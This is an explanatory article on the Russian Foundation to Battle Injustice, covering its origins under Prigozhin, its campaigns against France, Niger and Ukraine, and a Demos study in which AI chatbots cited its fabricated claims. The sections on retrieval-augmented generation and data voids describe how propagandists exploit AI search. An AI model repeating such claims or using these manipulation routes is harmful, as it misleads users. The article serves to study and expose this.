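# The Foundation to Battle Injustice: its origins, its claims and its use as a source by AI chatbots

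## What the Foundation to Battle Injustice is

The Foundation to Battle Injustice is a Russian organisation that presents itself as a human-rights group and publishes accusations of abuse against Western governments and Ukraine. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who led the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in March 2021. Its name is also shortened to R-FBI, r-FBI and FBR. The European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. It drew new attention in July 2026, when the British think tank Demos released *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, which means making web pages more likely to appear in AI answers. The researchers asked five AI models questions based on the Foundation's articles. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for the broadcaster Euronews, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned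 outlet*, that all five cited the Foundation favourably in some answers. One claim in those articles was that Ukraine puts the bodies of its dead soldiers into meat products.

### Prigozhin's quarrel with the FBI

On 26 February 2021 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) put Prigozhin on its wanted list and offered up to $250,000 for information leading to his arrest. According to The Moscow Times' *FBI Adds ‘Putin’s Chef’ to Wanted List, Offers $250K Reward* (2021), the FBI accused him of conspiracy to defraud the United States by sponsoring the Internet Research Agency. The agency was a St Petersburg "troll farm" whose staff posted online under hundreds of invented identities, and US prosecutors said it had interfered in American elections. Prigozhin called the listing a witch hunt.

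Prigozhin replied more fully a month later, in a letter dated 23 March to the Bureau's director, Christopher Wray. He demanded that the FBI stop offering a reward for his capture, saying the reward violated "several principles of human rights under international law". According to Business Recorder's *'Putin's chef' demands FBI remove him from wanted list* (2021), his catering company, Concord, posted the letter on a Russian social network the next day, along with a remark in which he called himself "a squeaky clean person".

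*Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025), the legal act by which the Council of the European Union put the Foundation on the EU's sanctions list, gives its date of creation as 23 March 2021, the same day as the letter. Prigozhin therefore made a human-rights complaint on his own behalf and set up a human-rights organisation on the same day. The timing does not prove that one motivated the other, but the Foundation's name makes it hard to see them as unrelated. Its Russian name, *Fond borby s repressiyami* (fund for the fight against repression), shortens to FBR, which is also the Russian abbreviation for the American FBI and appears in the Foundation's web address, fondfbr.ru. The English name keeps the wordplay by replacing "repression" with "injustice", so that "Foundation to Battle Injustice" shortens to FBI.

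In March 2021, according to a September report in the French daily Le Monde, Prigozhin announced that he would launch a foundation "against repression in the West". Many took the announcement as a provocation, Le Monde said, because his name had come up in cases of violence against journalists and Russian opposition figures. The newspaper saw the Foundation's English initials, FBI, as a sign of his love of trolling. The Foundation's representatives claimed to have financial, legal and informational resources for helping victims of abuse in Western countries. *Prigozhin’s influence agency offers sponsorship to French media* (2021), published by the Ukrainian media organisation IMI, includes extracts from Le Monde's report in English.

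Le Monde also saw a political logic in the foundation's work, because its examples of Western abuses give Vladimir Putin material for answering journalists' questions about human rights in Russia. He tends to respond to these questions by bringing up the French state's treatment of the "yellow vest" protesters or the prosecution of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

### The founder

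Prigozhin served nine years in prison at the end of the Soviet period, went into the restaurant trade, and grew rich on state contracts. Concord's catering for the Kremlin earned him the nickname "Putin's chef". For years he denied, in public and sometimes in court, accusations that he later said were true, and this is the most useful thing to know about him for the history of the Foundation.

Prigozhin long denied any connection to the Wagner Group. After the investigative non-profit Bellingcat published several articles linking him to it, he sued Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, in a British court. New America's *Yevgeny Prigozhin’s Legal Machine* (2024) draws on leaked emails from his Russian law firm about the case. The emails show that in August 2021, five months after Prigozhin created the Foundation, his British lawyer warned that a press release could lead the court to see the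 claim as abusive. Prigozhin's side pressed for publicity anyway. In September 2022 he announced that he had started Wagner himself on 1 May 2014, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Yevgeny Prigozhin confirms his connection to Wagner Group for the first time* (2022). He said he had denied it for so long because he did not want to betray his fighters.

Prigozhin also reversed his position on the Internet Research Agency. He had taken legal action against journalists who connected him with troll farms, but in February 2023 he told Der Spiegel reporters that he had never merely financed the agency: "I invented it, I created it, I ran it for a long time." The Moscow Times' *Wagner Founder Prigozhin Admits He Was Behind Russia's Infamous Troll Farms* also reports his justification that he had been protecting Russia's "information space" from Western propaganda.

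New America found that Prigozhin's legal campaign mixed trolling, publicity-seeking and smoke-screening with a practical wish to keep travelling and doing business abroad. In April 2019 his lawyers drafted a letter asking Donald Trump and congressional leaders to reappoint Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had indicted Prigozhin, so that Mueller could bring the case to trial. They seem never to have sent it. In November 2019 the same lawyers complained to Interpol that the American case was political. Interpol's review commission agreed in June 2020 and ordered the end of the "red notice", the request to police forces worldwide to detain him. An argument of that general kind had therefore already worked for Prigozhin once by the time he wrote to Wray about his human rights, so it would be a mistake to treat the Foundation as only a joke about initials.

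In June 2023 Prigozhin led Wagner in an armed mutiny. His men took Rostov and came within 200 kilometres of Moscow before they stood down, according to *Yevgeny Prigozhin*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab's collection of research on his activities. He died that August.

### Who runs the Foundation and who pays for it

In a Change.org petition, *The Foundation to Battle Injustice Opposes Violations of Children's Rights in Ukraine*, the Foundation describes its people as human-rights defenders "led by Mira Terada". Le Monde called her its figurehead in 2021, and in May 2024 the Daily Beast article *The U.S. Felon Succeeding Putin’s Notorious ‘Chef’* (Vavra, 2024) presented her as the heir to Prigozhin's influence work.

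Terada, whose name was Oksana Vovk until 2017, had faced criminal charges in the United States before she came to the Foundation. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Finnish border guards detained her at Helsinki airport on 15 December 2018 on an Interpol warrant requested by the US authorities, and that she was extradited to the United States on 20 June 2019. US prosecutors accused her of drug trafficking and money laundering between 2013 and 2016, when she lived there. She pleaded guilty to money laundering and so avoided a conviction for trafficking. Le Monde gave the same account of the plea and wrote that she spent two and a half years in jail.

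The date of her release is uncertain. Le Monde's figure of two and a half years, counted from December 2018, would put it in about June 2021, three months after the Foundation was created, but her lawyer had spoken of possible parole after 17 months in custody. If Le Monde's figure is right and her custody was unbroken, somebody else did the work of setting up the organisation. It is not known who that was, or how much authority she has, since "figurehead" and "led by" describe different jobs.

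The EU's documents do not make clear whether Terada heads the Foundation. The decision by the Council of the European Union mentions her in its entry for a sister organisation, the BRICS Journalists Association, in a sentence that could mean she heads either body. The decision did not add her to the list of sanctioned persons. Its entry for the Foundation gives a date of creation and a website, but no address, registration date or registration number, all of which the decision gives for two other organisations, a Moscow think tank and a web company in Crimea.

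Who pays for the Foundation is also unknown. Prigozhin founded it and was openly named on its website in 2021, so he presumably funded it, but this is unconfirmed. The Council named no funder for the Foundation, although it alleged that Russian military intelligence financially supported the Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. It found that the Foundation is responsible for, implements and supports actions and policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation", which does not establish that the government pays for it. Putin said after the mutiny, as DFRLab noted, that the federal budget had fully funded Wagner, but he was speaking of the mercenaries, not the Foundation.

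The Foundation survived Prigozhin's death. Most of his business empire stayed in his family, according to New America, but nobody has shown whether the Foundation did too. The Council says that since August 2023 the Foundation has helped to amplify the output of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian disinformation operation named by Microsoft's threat analysts. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* describes the network behind the operation as one of those responsible for the most viral hoaxes about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his family. Some of its stories reached millions of views, at times with the help of Western politicians who repeated them. The Council's word "amplify" does not make clear how much the Foundation invents itself and how much it passes on.

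### What it publishes

In its first months, the Foundation posted cases of violence against citizens of Western countries on its website. Le Monde noted that the cases were real. The United States was the main target, and most of the victims were African American. By September 2021 the Foundation was also writing to French media and associations, offering money for work on police violence. A representative whom Le Monde reached by phone repeatedly brought up the "tariff" for a collaboration, in which journalists could write their own articles or adapt ones the Foundation sent them.

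The Foundation also regularly publishes appeals to international bodies and the public. In one open letter it asked the UN Human Rights Council to act on American police violence, and Modern Ghana's *Russian human rights activists urge the UN to stop* repeated the letter's description of its senders in the headline. The Foundation also called for a humanitarian mission to the United States and an emergency meeting of the Security Council, which is a separate body from the Human Rights Council. In the Change.org petition, the Foundation accuses Ukraine's security service of violence against minors and of forcing them to incriminate themselves. It cites itself as the source for its claim that about 25 minors face criminal prosecution and some 350 more face administrative cases.

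The "investigations" that Demos drew on are more ambitious. One of them, about alleged cryptocurrency mining by people around Zelensky, was supposedly the result of months of work. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by the Demos study's lead author, describes this material as full of statistics, with few hedges and invented accounts of who learned what from whom. It looks like careful reporting, but readers have no practical way to trace its claims back to a person who could be questioned.

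The Foundation describes all of this as human-rights work and, in Nilsson-Julien's summary, presents itself as a non-governmental organisation that exposes discrimination and censorship and investigates persecution. The Council calls it "a fake human-rights defence NGO". That phrase has legal consequences, but the Council does not explain what makes a rights group fake. Its reasons are three sentences and a legal conclusion, which list operations against France and Ukraine.

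Reporting from 2021, four years before the sanctions, gives some grounds for calling the Foundation "fake". The Foundation claimed to collaborate with recognised organisations, including Amnesty International, but Amnesty told Le Monde that it had never cooperated with the Foundation in any way. The Foundation's founder also commanded a force whose members were accused of war crimes. However, the abuses it publicised at that time had happened, and many genuine campaigners also choose their cases partly for political reasons. For 2021, then, "fake" fits the claimed partnerships and arguably the purpose, but it fits the content badly. It fits the content much better once the Foundation is publishing stories about human remains in meat.

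The EU's term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) covers both periods. It means deliberate, coordinated attempts by a foreign actor to manipulate public information, and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) applied it to the Foundation in *Russian hybrid threats* (2025). The definition is based on the actor's conduct, not on whether each statement is true. A genuine video of police brutality can be part of a FIMI operation if a foreign actor spreads it covertly and in a coordinated way. This makes the term broader than "disinformation". It is also easier to apply too broadly, because outsiders find it harder to check who is acting and how than to check whether a statement is false.

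### The BRICS Journalists Association

The Council describes the BRICS Journalists Association as a Russian non-governmental organisation linked to the Foundation, and the EEAS says Prigozhin created both. The association takes its name from BRICS, a group of states named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Council accuses the association of spreading pro-Russian stories "under the guise of independent journalism", including fake content that originated with Storm-1516. The EU listed both organisations on the same day.

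The pairing is useful because the human-rights group can make an accusation and the association of journalists can report it, which looks like independent coverage to readers who do not know that the two have a common founder. A story that appears on both sites therefore counts as one source. People can discover the connection by looking up who founded the two organizations, but software that gathers pages by topic may not check.

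### How a chatbot comes to cite a web page

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produces text from patterns it learned in training. On its own, it has no information about events after its training ended, and it cannot reliably trace a statement to its source because it keeps no catalogue of the documents it learned from. Developers address both problems by connecting the model to a search engine. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Miller explains as searching the live internet for sources before answering.

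In outline, the system turns a user's question into one or more search queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system opens some of them, picks out passages that seem to match the question, and gives these to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer using the passages and what it retained from training, and links to the pages it used.

Unreliable material may not reach a chatbot's user, either because the search engine ranks it too low for the system to open or because the model identifies it as unreliable. Otherwise, the user sees the claim with a link beside it. The link shows only that the system found and used the page, though it looks like a footnote from someone who checked the claim. A link is also not always an endorsement, since a model can cite an article to reject it. Counting how often chatbots link to the Foundation is therefore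 a weak measure of how often they spread its claims, and researchers have to read how the answers use the page.

A data void is a question on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search brings up mainly unreliable ones. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* identifies such topics as the weak spot of AI search, at a time when 42 percent of US adults use chatbots to look for information.

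Invented stories create data voids almost automatically. Thousands of reliable articles cover Ukraine's power cuts, but no journalist had reason to deny that Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining was causing them until somebody made up the claim. For a while, the only pages that match a question about the claim are those of its inventor and the sites that copied it. Someone who asks why Ukraine is short of electricity will get ordinary news coverage, but someone who asks about the president's mining business may get the Foundation. Fact-checkers can fill the gap, but they first have to hear of the story and decide that it is worth denying, even though a denial will bring it to more people's notice.

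## Campaigns against the United States and France, 2021 to 2023

The Foundation first turned to France in the late summer of 2021. It started with police violence, a subject on which French reporters and campaigners already had plenty of true material, rather than with invented stories.

### The offer to French journalists and associations

Several French media outlets, and associations that work on police violence, received a message signed "Ivan Karamazov". The writer professed concern about violence and racism among French police officers and wrote, "We are willing to finance an informational campaign on the subject of police violence." The French word for "campaign" was misspelt. The name was probably a pseudonym, since Ivan Karamazov is one of the brothers in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. These details come from the Le Monde extracts that IMI published.

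The signatories said they were open to any form of "cooperation" with journalists, including publishing articles in the English- and Russian-language outlets of Prigozhin's media empire. Le Monde had the impression that anyone who showed a vague interest in police violence or racism against minorities could have received a subsidy. No amounts appear in the extracts. When the newspaper asked by telephone why the Foundation cared about France, the Foundation's representative barely followed the questions.

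The offer almost certainly came from the Foundation. The signatories said they were from the organisation, and when Le Monde phoned, the representative discussed terms. Investigators of online influence usually have less direct evidence, such as shared servers, registration records and posting times, and can only establish who was probably responsible.

The extracts mention no outlet or association that accepted the offer. Le Monde had not received the message itself, so presumably a recipient showed it to the newspaper. No other reaction can be inferred. The offer came seven months before the French presidential election, but there is no sign that it led to any articles. Accepting it would have been risky for a campaigner, because once it came out that the founder of Wagner had paid for a campaign against police brutality, defenders of the police could have dismissed the campaign's evidence,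 however sound, as Russian propaganda.

Colin Gérard, a doctoral researcher on Russian information influence, told Le Monde that the Foundation had become more active in the early summer of 2021. He saw it as new that the Foundation was targeting France, and doing so through themes usually associated with the left. Prigozhin himself had already worked against French interests in Africa, where his operations supported political forces hostile to Paris, using among others the activist Kemi Seba, whom Le Monde calls antisemitic. The newspaper placed Prigozhin among Russians who take up influence projects abroad, with or without the authorities' prior consent, in the hope of a later reward. If so, the approach to French journalists may have been his own initiative, and it does not by itself show that anyone in the Kremlin ordered it.

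### Aleksandr Ionov and a candidate for governor

In the same summer, Aleksandr Ionov, whom the American government accuses of working with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), took an interest in the Foundation. Ionov was the founder and president of the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, which had connections with separatists and anti-establishment groups in the United States. The account of his dealings comes from *Treasury Targets the Kremlin’s Continued Malign Political Influence Operations* (2022), a U.S. Department of the Treasury press release of 29 July that announced sanctions against him. The Treasury calls Ionov a "co-optee", someone whom an intelligence service recruits to carry out particular assignments and report on people and events.

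In its only sentence about the Foundation, the Treasury alleges that in the summer of 2021 Ionov "sought to collaborate" with it about "the feasibility of directly supporting a specific candidate" in a 2022 election for governor of an American state. The Treasury does not allege that the Foundation agreed, that the two sides studied the feasibility of such support, or that a candidate received money or other assistance. It does not name the candidate or the state.

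The Treasury also alleges that in the summer of 2021 Ionov told the FSB about the political ambitions of an American known to the US authorities, and that the FSB expressed an interest in this person. The Treasury does not identify the person as the candidate for governor whom Ionov wanted to discuss with the Foundation, though the season matches. Without that identification, the Foundation's only link to the FSB in this affair is Ionov himself.

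The department is more definite about Ionov's other activities, which were not the Foundation's work. From at least the summer of 2020 he worked with the FSB to identify points of social and political conflict in the United States. He then supported, usually with money, organisations that he and the intelligence services expected to cause disturbances. His own movement received funds from a Russian charity trust that Putin created and that collects money from state companies and oligarchs. Ionov also registered the domain of STOP-Imperialism, a website in English and Russian that called itself an information agency and did not disclose who ran it.

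Ionov's record helps to explain why the Foundation would have looked like a suitable partner. He gave money to American groups with grievances of their own, and by September the Foundation was offering money to French ones. The two also had a cause in common. Ionov had set up a website to raise money for the legal fees of Maria Butina, a Russian who pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent. By his own account, it had raised about $30,000 by March 2019. The Foundation's figurehead, Mira Terada, had also been in prison in the United States, and Le Monde quoted a description of her as a "victim of American arbitrariness".

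The release contains no messages or payment records, and the Foundation was not among the four organisations that the Treasury sanctioned that day. The Justice Department unsealed a criminal indictment of Ionov at the same time, but an indictment is also an accusation. The Treasury's account supports only the narrow finding that, within months of the Foundation's creation, a man allegedly working with the FSB saw it as a possible means of intervening in an American election. There is no documented effect on any race for governor.

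The same passage of the release connects Ionov with Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's wider influence operation, which included the Internet Research Agency. According to the Treasury, Lakhta spent tens of millions of dollars and targeted audiences in the United States, Europe, Ukraine and Russia. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, called the Foundation a structure of Project Lakhta in its 2025 report on Storm-1516, published by its parent body, the SGDSN. This link is relevant to the third case because Lakhta had been running campaigns against France in Africa for years.

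### The accusation that French soldiers abducted children in Niger

False stories about the French military were circulating in the Sahel well before the Foundation produced its own. After France handed back a base at Gossi, in Mali, pictures appeared of a mass grave nearby. According to an agency report carried by Seed Daily, the French army denied involvement and released drone images which, it said, showed Russian mercenaries burying the corpses several days earlier. After France withdrew from Mali and Burkina Faso, Niger became the centre of its campaign against jihadist groups. In February 2023 false reports of jihadist attacks, a coup and a bombardment spread widely on Nigerien social media. AFP (2023) examined five of them, including a video with more than a million views in which a France 24 presenter appeared to announce heavy gunfire. AFP could not identify who made them, and the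 Foundation has no known link to these reports or to the Gossi pictures.

Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president on 26 July 2023. The Council of the European Union accuses the Foundation of involvement in a campaign alleging that French soldiers had kidnapped children from Niger "just after the military coup d'état in 2023". "Just after" could date either the alleged kidnappings or the campaign.

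The Foundation claims the story as its own. In a 2024 article, *L'épouse de Zelinsky impliquée dans le trafic d'enfants ukrainiens destinés aux pédophiles*, Terada wrote that the Foundation had carried out two widely publicised investigations in 2023, one into trafficking in Ukrainian children and one into trafficking in Nigerien children. For the second, she linked to a page in the French section of the Foundation's website. The earliest known publication is therefore the Foundation's, between the coup and the end of 2023. Prigozhin died on 23 August, four weeks after the coup, and it is unclear whether he was still alive when the story appeared.

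EU institutions differ on whether the BRICS Journalists Association also took part in the campaign. The Council's decision attributes the campaign to the Foundation, and its separate entry for the association does not mention Niger. In a statement the same day, the EEAS attributed the campaign to both organisations. The decision deserves more weight because it is the legal text and sets out the case against each organisation separately, whereas the EEAS compressed the two entries into one sentence. The difference may be small in practice, since VIGINUM describes the association as dependent on the Foundation and reports, with some caution, that Terada runs both.

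Neither the Council nor the EEAS mentions any witnesses, places or numbers of children. The 2024 article, whose main target is Ukraine's first lady, gives an idea of how the Foundation supports a charge of this kind. Terada presents three mothers, each with a full name and a home town, and three anonymous insiders, including a former Ukrainian border guard. One mother believes her son is in England because an anonymous social media user sent her a photograph and said it came from the outskirts of London. The user did not reply to the Foundation. Another mother has no picture and relies on a friend who saw a girl on a bus who looked like her daughter. The Foundation arrives at a figure of at least 1,800 stolen children, broken down by region, from material like this. The article offers no proof that any of these children was taken, or even exists. It was published later and concerns another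 country, so it can illustrate the Foundation's method but cannot establish what happened in Niger.

It is uncertain how far the Niger story spread. The Foundation itself described it as "widely publicised", and the EU's texts name no outlet or account that repeated it. Prigozhin's network certainly had the means to spread such a story in French-speaking Africa. VIGINUM described those means in SGDSN's *Guerre en Ukraine* (2025), a review of three years of Russian information operations. Lakhta used several dozen fake X accounts and Facebook pages, run from French-speaking African countries since late 2021. It also paid African media to publish articles, and it organised sham demonstrations so that people spreading a rumour online could cite an event in the street.

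VIGINUM's main example is a different accusation, that the French government was preparing to send African immigrants to fight in Ukraine. Lakhta ran it in April 2024 and revived it in January 2025 with a forged advertisement in which France's public employment service sought explosives engineers in Cameroon. A Facebook page then posted a video of a supposed applicant. VIGINUM judged the campaign's impact weak. Lakhta's African pages are a plausible channel for the Niger story, but the review mentions neither the Foundation nor abducted children, and nobody has shown that the pages carried the story.

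On 9 August 2023, the French foreign and armed forces ministries' *Communiqué conjoint* (2023) firmly denied what it called new and unfounded accusations by the leaders of the coup in Niger. The ministries maintained that French troops were in the country at the request of its legitimate authorities, to fight terrorist groups, and dismissed the accusations as a diversion while West African states were trying to mediate. The ministries were replying to the junta, not to the Foundation.

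VOA reported in 2023 that a French unit working with VIGINUM had identified about 100 accounts linked to Russia or Wagner that published anti-French content. The information came from two anonymous diplomats involved in the project, and Reuters could not independently confirm the details. No fact-check of the child-abduction story or official French reply to it has come to light. The EU's July 2025 announcement, nearly two years after the coup, seems to be the first official response to mention the story.

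Even then the Council said only that the accusation belonged to an information operation, not that it was false. The word "fabricated" comes from the Kyiv Independent's *EU slaps new sanctions on Russia over hybrid threats, disinformation*, which cites no evidence beyond the EU's announcement. There are still good reasons to agree with the newspaper. If soldiers had carried off children, there would be parents, neighbours and missing-person reports, and a junta that wanted French troops out of the country would have had every reason to put those parents on television. No such evidence has surfaced. This is an argument from silence, though a fairly strong one given who was in power, and an investigation that checked the Foundation's article claim by claim would be better.

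### From real cases to invented crimes

Limited evidence suggests that the Foundation moved from publicising real abuses to inventing crimes. Le Monde looked at the Foundation's website in 2021 and found real cases. The EU cited one campaign from 2023 in a legal text that had to justify sanctions, so it probably chose a bad one. Nobody has checked the Foundation's articles year by year. The Foundation may have published invented stories early on, or continued to publish genuine cases of police violence long after 2021.

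If the change was as sharp as these examples suggest, Europe's response to the invasion of Ukraine may partly explain it. In March 2022 the EU suspended the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's main media for foreign audiences. According to the SGDSN review, this greatly reduced their audience but also drove their activity underground, and new covert operations appeared alongside the old ones. An organisation that wants French newspapers to run stories about real police violence needs French journalists who will work with it. The war made Russian money much harder to accept, so the Foundation had good reason to write and publish stories itself.

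The choice of children as victims also fits the events of 2023. That March, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. A story in which French soldiers steal African children turns the same accusation on a Western government. Terada's later article implicates the wife of a former president of the court, again without evidence that a reader could check. VIGINUM noticed a similar reversal in the story about African immigrants, which Lakhta spread against France while Russia faced accusations of forcing African students and migrants to fight in Ukraine. The link between the warrant and the Foundation's story about Niger is an inference, but the theme recurred in August 2023, when Storm-1516, the operation whose stories the Foundation later amplified, accused Britain's Prince Andrew of abducting children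 in Ukraine.

Storm-1516 regularly supplied the Foundation's circle with invented stories about Western countries. The SGDSN report covers 77 of its operations between August 2023 and early March 2025. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine's image, and the other 42 targeted Western governments and public figures, elections, or the Russian opposition. One video accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president in 2024, of sexual assault drew more than five million views on X in under 24 hours. In France, a fake website for President Macron's electoral coalition promised voters 100 euros for their support in the 2024 parliamentary elections.

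VIGINUM found that influencers connected with Prigozhin's organisations amplified nearly all of these operations, and that the most active were members of, or contributors to, the Foundation and the BRICS Journalists Association. Some relayed nearly every story within hours of its first appearance. From this timing and the ties among those involved, VIGINUM concluded that someone had probably asked them to do it. This is good evidence of coordination, but it does not show that the Foundation wrote the stories. VIGINUM also found that the Foundation published some of its own "investigations" on CopyCop, a network of at least 293 websites that Storm-1516 used for nearly all its operations. Many of these sites posed as local news outlets.

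The Foundation openly offered to pay local voices in France in 2021, and a similar payment is alleged in the American election of 2024. The Council of the European Union accuses Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian blogger from Sydney, of paying an American influencer to post a Storm-1516 video that falsely showed voter fraud in the state of Georgia. VIGINUM links Boikov to the Foundation and believes he acted as a go-between for the payment. The source of the money is not known.

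## The claims about Ukraine that Demos tested

For the Demos study, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 narratives, meaning single factual claims or storylines, from ten of the Foundation's articles. Nilsson-Julien describes two of the subjects, the false stories that Ukraine turns its dead soldiers into meat products and that cryptocurrency mining by people around President Zelensky explains the country's power cuts. Miller called the chosen claims "lurid" and told Euronews that they have no place in mainstream discussion. Claims this extreme are suitable for testing whether chatbots reject absurd stories, but not for estimating how much of the Foundation's whole output is invented.

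The meat story alleges an atrocity, and the mining story alleges high-level corruption. Child trafficking is another of the Foundation's themes, as in Terada's 2024 article about the president's wife.

### Dead soldiers in meat products

In this false story, Ukraine sends processed human meat to warehouses at the front and to retail chains at home. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cited a Foundation article as evidence for the story. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien mentions any factory, brand, laboratory result or named witness that would support it.

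If the story were true, a DNA test on a single tin could easily prove it. Many people would also be involved, since workers would have to transport the bodies to a plant, process them and pack the meat, drivers, army quartermasters and shop staff would handle the tins, and thousands of people would eat the contents.

Ukrainians do examine what is in army tins. In October 2024, after numerous complaints from soldiers, the outlet NGL.media published an investigation. *Ukrainian Armed Forces received 11,000 cans of inedible canned meat* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that laboratory tests had found 22.4 percent meat in canned pork that should have contained 59 percent. In the Kyiv Independent's *Quality of food supplied to Ukrainian army raises red flags*, a commanding officer described cans containing animal skin, cords and soft tendons. These results do not refute the Foundation directly,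 because a test for meat content does not identify the species. But soldiers, laboratory staff and journalists were willing to embarrass the army over tinned pork, so it is hard to believe that such people would keep quiet about human remains.

The scandal may have inspired the story's setting of army stores and bad tinned food, though no evidence connects it with the Foundation's article. The story also touches on another real and painful subject, the return of dead soldiers. Ukraine and Russia exchange soldiers' bodies under agreements reached in Istanbul, and Russian media have falsely reported that Ukraine refused to collect its dead. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, published the official denial.

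Russian propagandists had told similar stories before. The newspaper Izvestia once reported that a platoon of Ukrainian "cannibals" had been discovered. Its evidence was a can labelled "relics of Motorola". Motorola was the nickname of a Russian militant who had died in occupied Donetsk. The can held ordinary meat, and a Ukrainian veteran had made up the wrapper, according to Detector Media's *A platoon of "cannibals" was found in the village of Novoselovka*. Another false story was that Ukraine planned to bury its soldiers in biodegradable bags to fertilise the soil. Spravdi's *Russians Write Soldiers of the AFU to Be Buried in Biodegradable Bags* traces the footage to a video about an Italian company's burial capsules.

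The largest group of such fakes concerns organs. Detector Media's *The darknet allegedly sells the heart of a Ukrainian soldier* describes a campaign, known as Black Transplantology, that began in 2014. A more recent version, aimed at Colombians, claimed that a volunteer's body had been returned home without its organs. EDMO's *Mass deaths and organs of foreign soldiers* notes that the man was in fact listed as missing.

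Fact-checkers rebutted these older stories individually. They don't seem to have published a separate rebuttal of the meat story, perhaps because few people had heard of it before Demos asked chatbots about it.

### Cryptocurrency mining and the blackouts

The mining story can be traced in much more detail because a long English version circulates under the byline of Lucas Leiroz. *Zelensky's crypto farms* (Leiroz, 2026), dated 24 January, presents the story as the result of a "months-long investigation" by the Foundation. Nilsson-Julien quotes an answer from the French company Mistral's model that repeats part of a sentence in the article almost word for word, so Demos probably worked from the same text.

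According to the article, officials have set up Bitcoin mining farms at three nuclear and four thermal power stations. They supposedly connect the farms directly to the plants, bypassing official metering, and pass the profits to Zelensky's circle. The article calls these farms the main cause of the blackouts. The claim that the farms exist is unsupported, and the claim that they are the main cause of the blackouts is false. The story seems believable at first because Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for new coins by guessing numbers, uses a lot of electricity.

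The evidence consists mostly of statements by at least six anonymous people, including an engineer at Energoatom, the state nuclear company, and a high-ranking official in Zelensky's office. The article also includes photographs that sources supposedly took in secret near the Kryvyi Rih thermal plant, but racks of computers look much the same anywhere, and the captions don't give enough detail to confirm the location. The article promises recorded conversations between managers but quotes none. It names two commentators, Warren Thornton and John Varoli, who talk about corruption in general and don't mention mining.

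Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. It puts five to eight farms at each of four thermal plants, or 20 to 32 in all, plus others at nuclear plants, but gives a national total of 15 to 20. Several buildings might make up one "large" farm, but the article does not explain this. It also claims that Zelensky has accumulated "billions", though the scheme supposedly began in 2022 and earns $10 million to $20 million a month. Even at the higher rate, four years of mining would bring in about $960 million.

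The most technical passage is better because its arithmetic is sound. A specialist calculates that 1.5 gigawatts of modern machines would make about 60 billion billion guesses a second, compared with 1,000 to 1,700 billion billion worldwide. The network issues about 450 bitcoins a day, so the farms would earn 16 to 27 of them. But the calculation assumes that the farms use 10 to 20 percent of the stations' capacity. It shows what such farms would earn and gives no reason to think that they exist.

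Russian attacks on the power grid are the well-documented cause of Ukraine's blackouts. The missile campaign against the grid began on 10 October 2022, as StopFake notes. By June 2024 Russia had destroyed 9.2 gigawatts of capacity, according to the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, cited by the Kyiv Independent. Nationwide power cuts had begun in mid-May. The winter in which the mining article appeared brought more massive attacks and temperatures of minus 20. EEAS's *Same-sex Marriages as an “EU Membership Requirement”, Accusations of Interference into Elections* (2026) attributes that winter's shortages to the bombing. The Foundation puts the farms' peak demand at 1.5 to 3 gigawatts, at most a third of what Russia had destroyed by June 2024. The comparison is rough, since crews repaired some of the damage and Russia later did more. Still, even if all the farms existed, mining would not be the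 main cause of the blackouts.

The article never mentions the strikes. It attributes the shortage to underfunding, worn-out equipment and corruption, and says corruption scandals became more frequent after 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion. In a paragraph about corruption, it notes that three thermal plants lost all their generating capacity in April and May 2024, but not that Russia had renewed its assault on the grid at the time.

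The Foundation's mining story draws on a real corruption case that became public in November 2025. Ukrainian anti-corruption investigators alleged that companies had to pay kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent on contracts with Energoatom, the Kyiv Independent reported. The scheme implicated two sitting ministers and several of Zelensky's friends, according to Lawfare. The Foundation summarises this case and then gives many of the same people roles in the invented mining scheme. It also reuses the percentage, claiming that a former Energoatom security director takes 10 to 15 percent of the mining turnover. The main difference is that cryptocurrency is the source of the money in the mining story, rather than a way of moving dirty money as in the Foundation's summary of the real case.

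A member of parliament from Zelensky's party had predicted this, saying in a report carried by Newsday that the country's enemies would treat the scandal as an argument for stopping aid. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, used the scandal in a fake report claiming that Zelensky had ordered strikes on Ukrainian hospitals as a distraction, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches disinfo campaign over corruption scandal engulfing Ukraine*.

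Illegal mining is also real. Forkast's *Secret Ukraine crypto farm shut down amid suspected power theft* describes a raid by Ukraine's security service on what may have been the country's largest underground farm, which officials thought had probably caused blackouts. There the state was closing down suspected thieves, the reverse of what the Foundation alleges. Shortages caused by mining are better documented in Russia. When StopFake rebutted an earlier fake on the subject, it pointed out that electricity consumption in the Irkutsk region has risen by 172 percent since 2017, largely because of unregistered mining.

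No rebuttal of the January article itself has surfaced, but several similar earlier claims have been debunked. Detector Media's *Lies that Ukrainians in Europe are illegally connecting to power grids* addresses a forged Euronews video claiming that Ukrainian refugees stole power for mining and caused shortages across Europe. Another claim was that oligarchs caused the blackouts by switching off the electricity on purpose. Detector Media's *Blackout of power to be supposedly artificially created by Ukrainian oligarchs* reports the Ukrainian government's response that Russian attacks were responsible.

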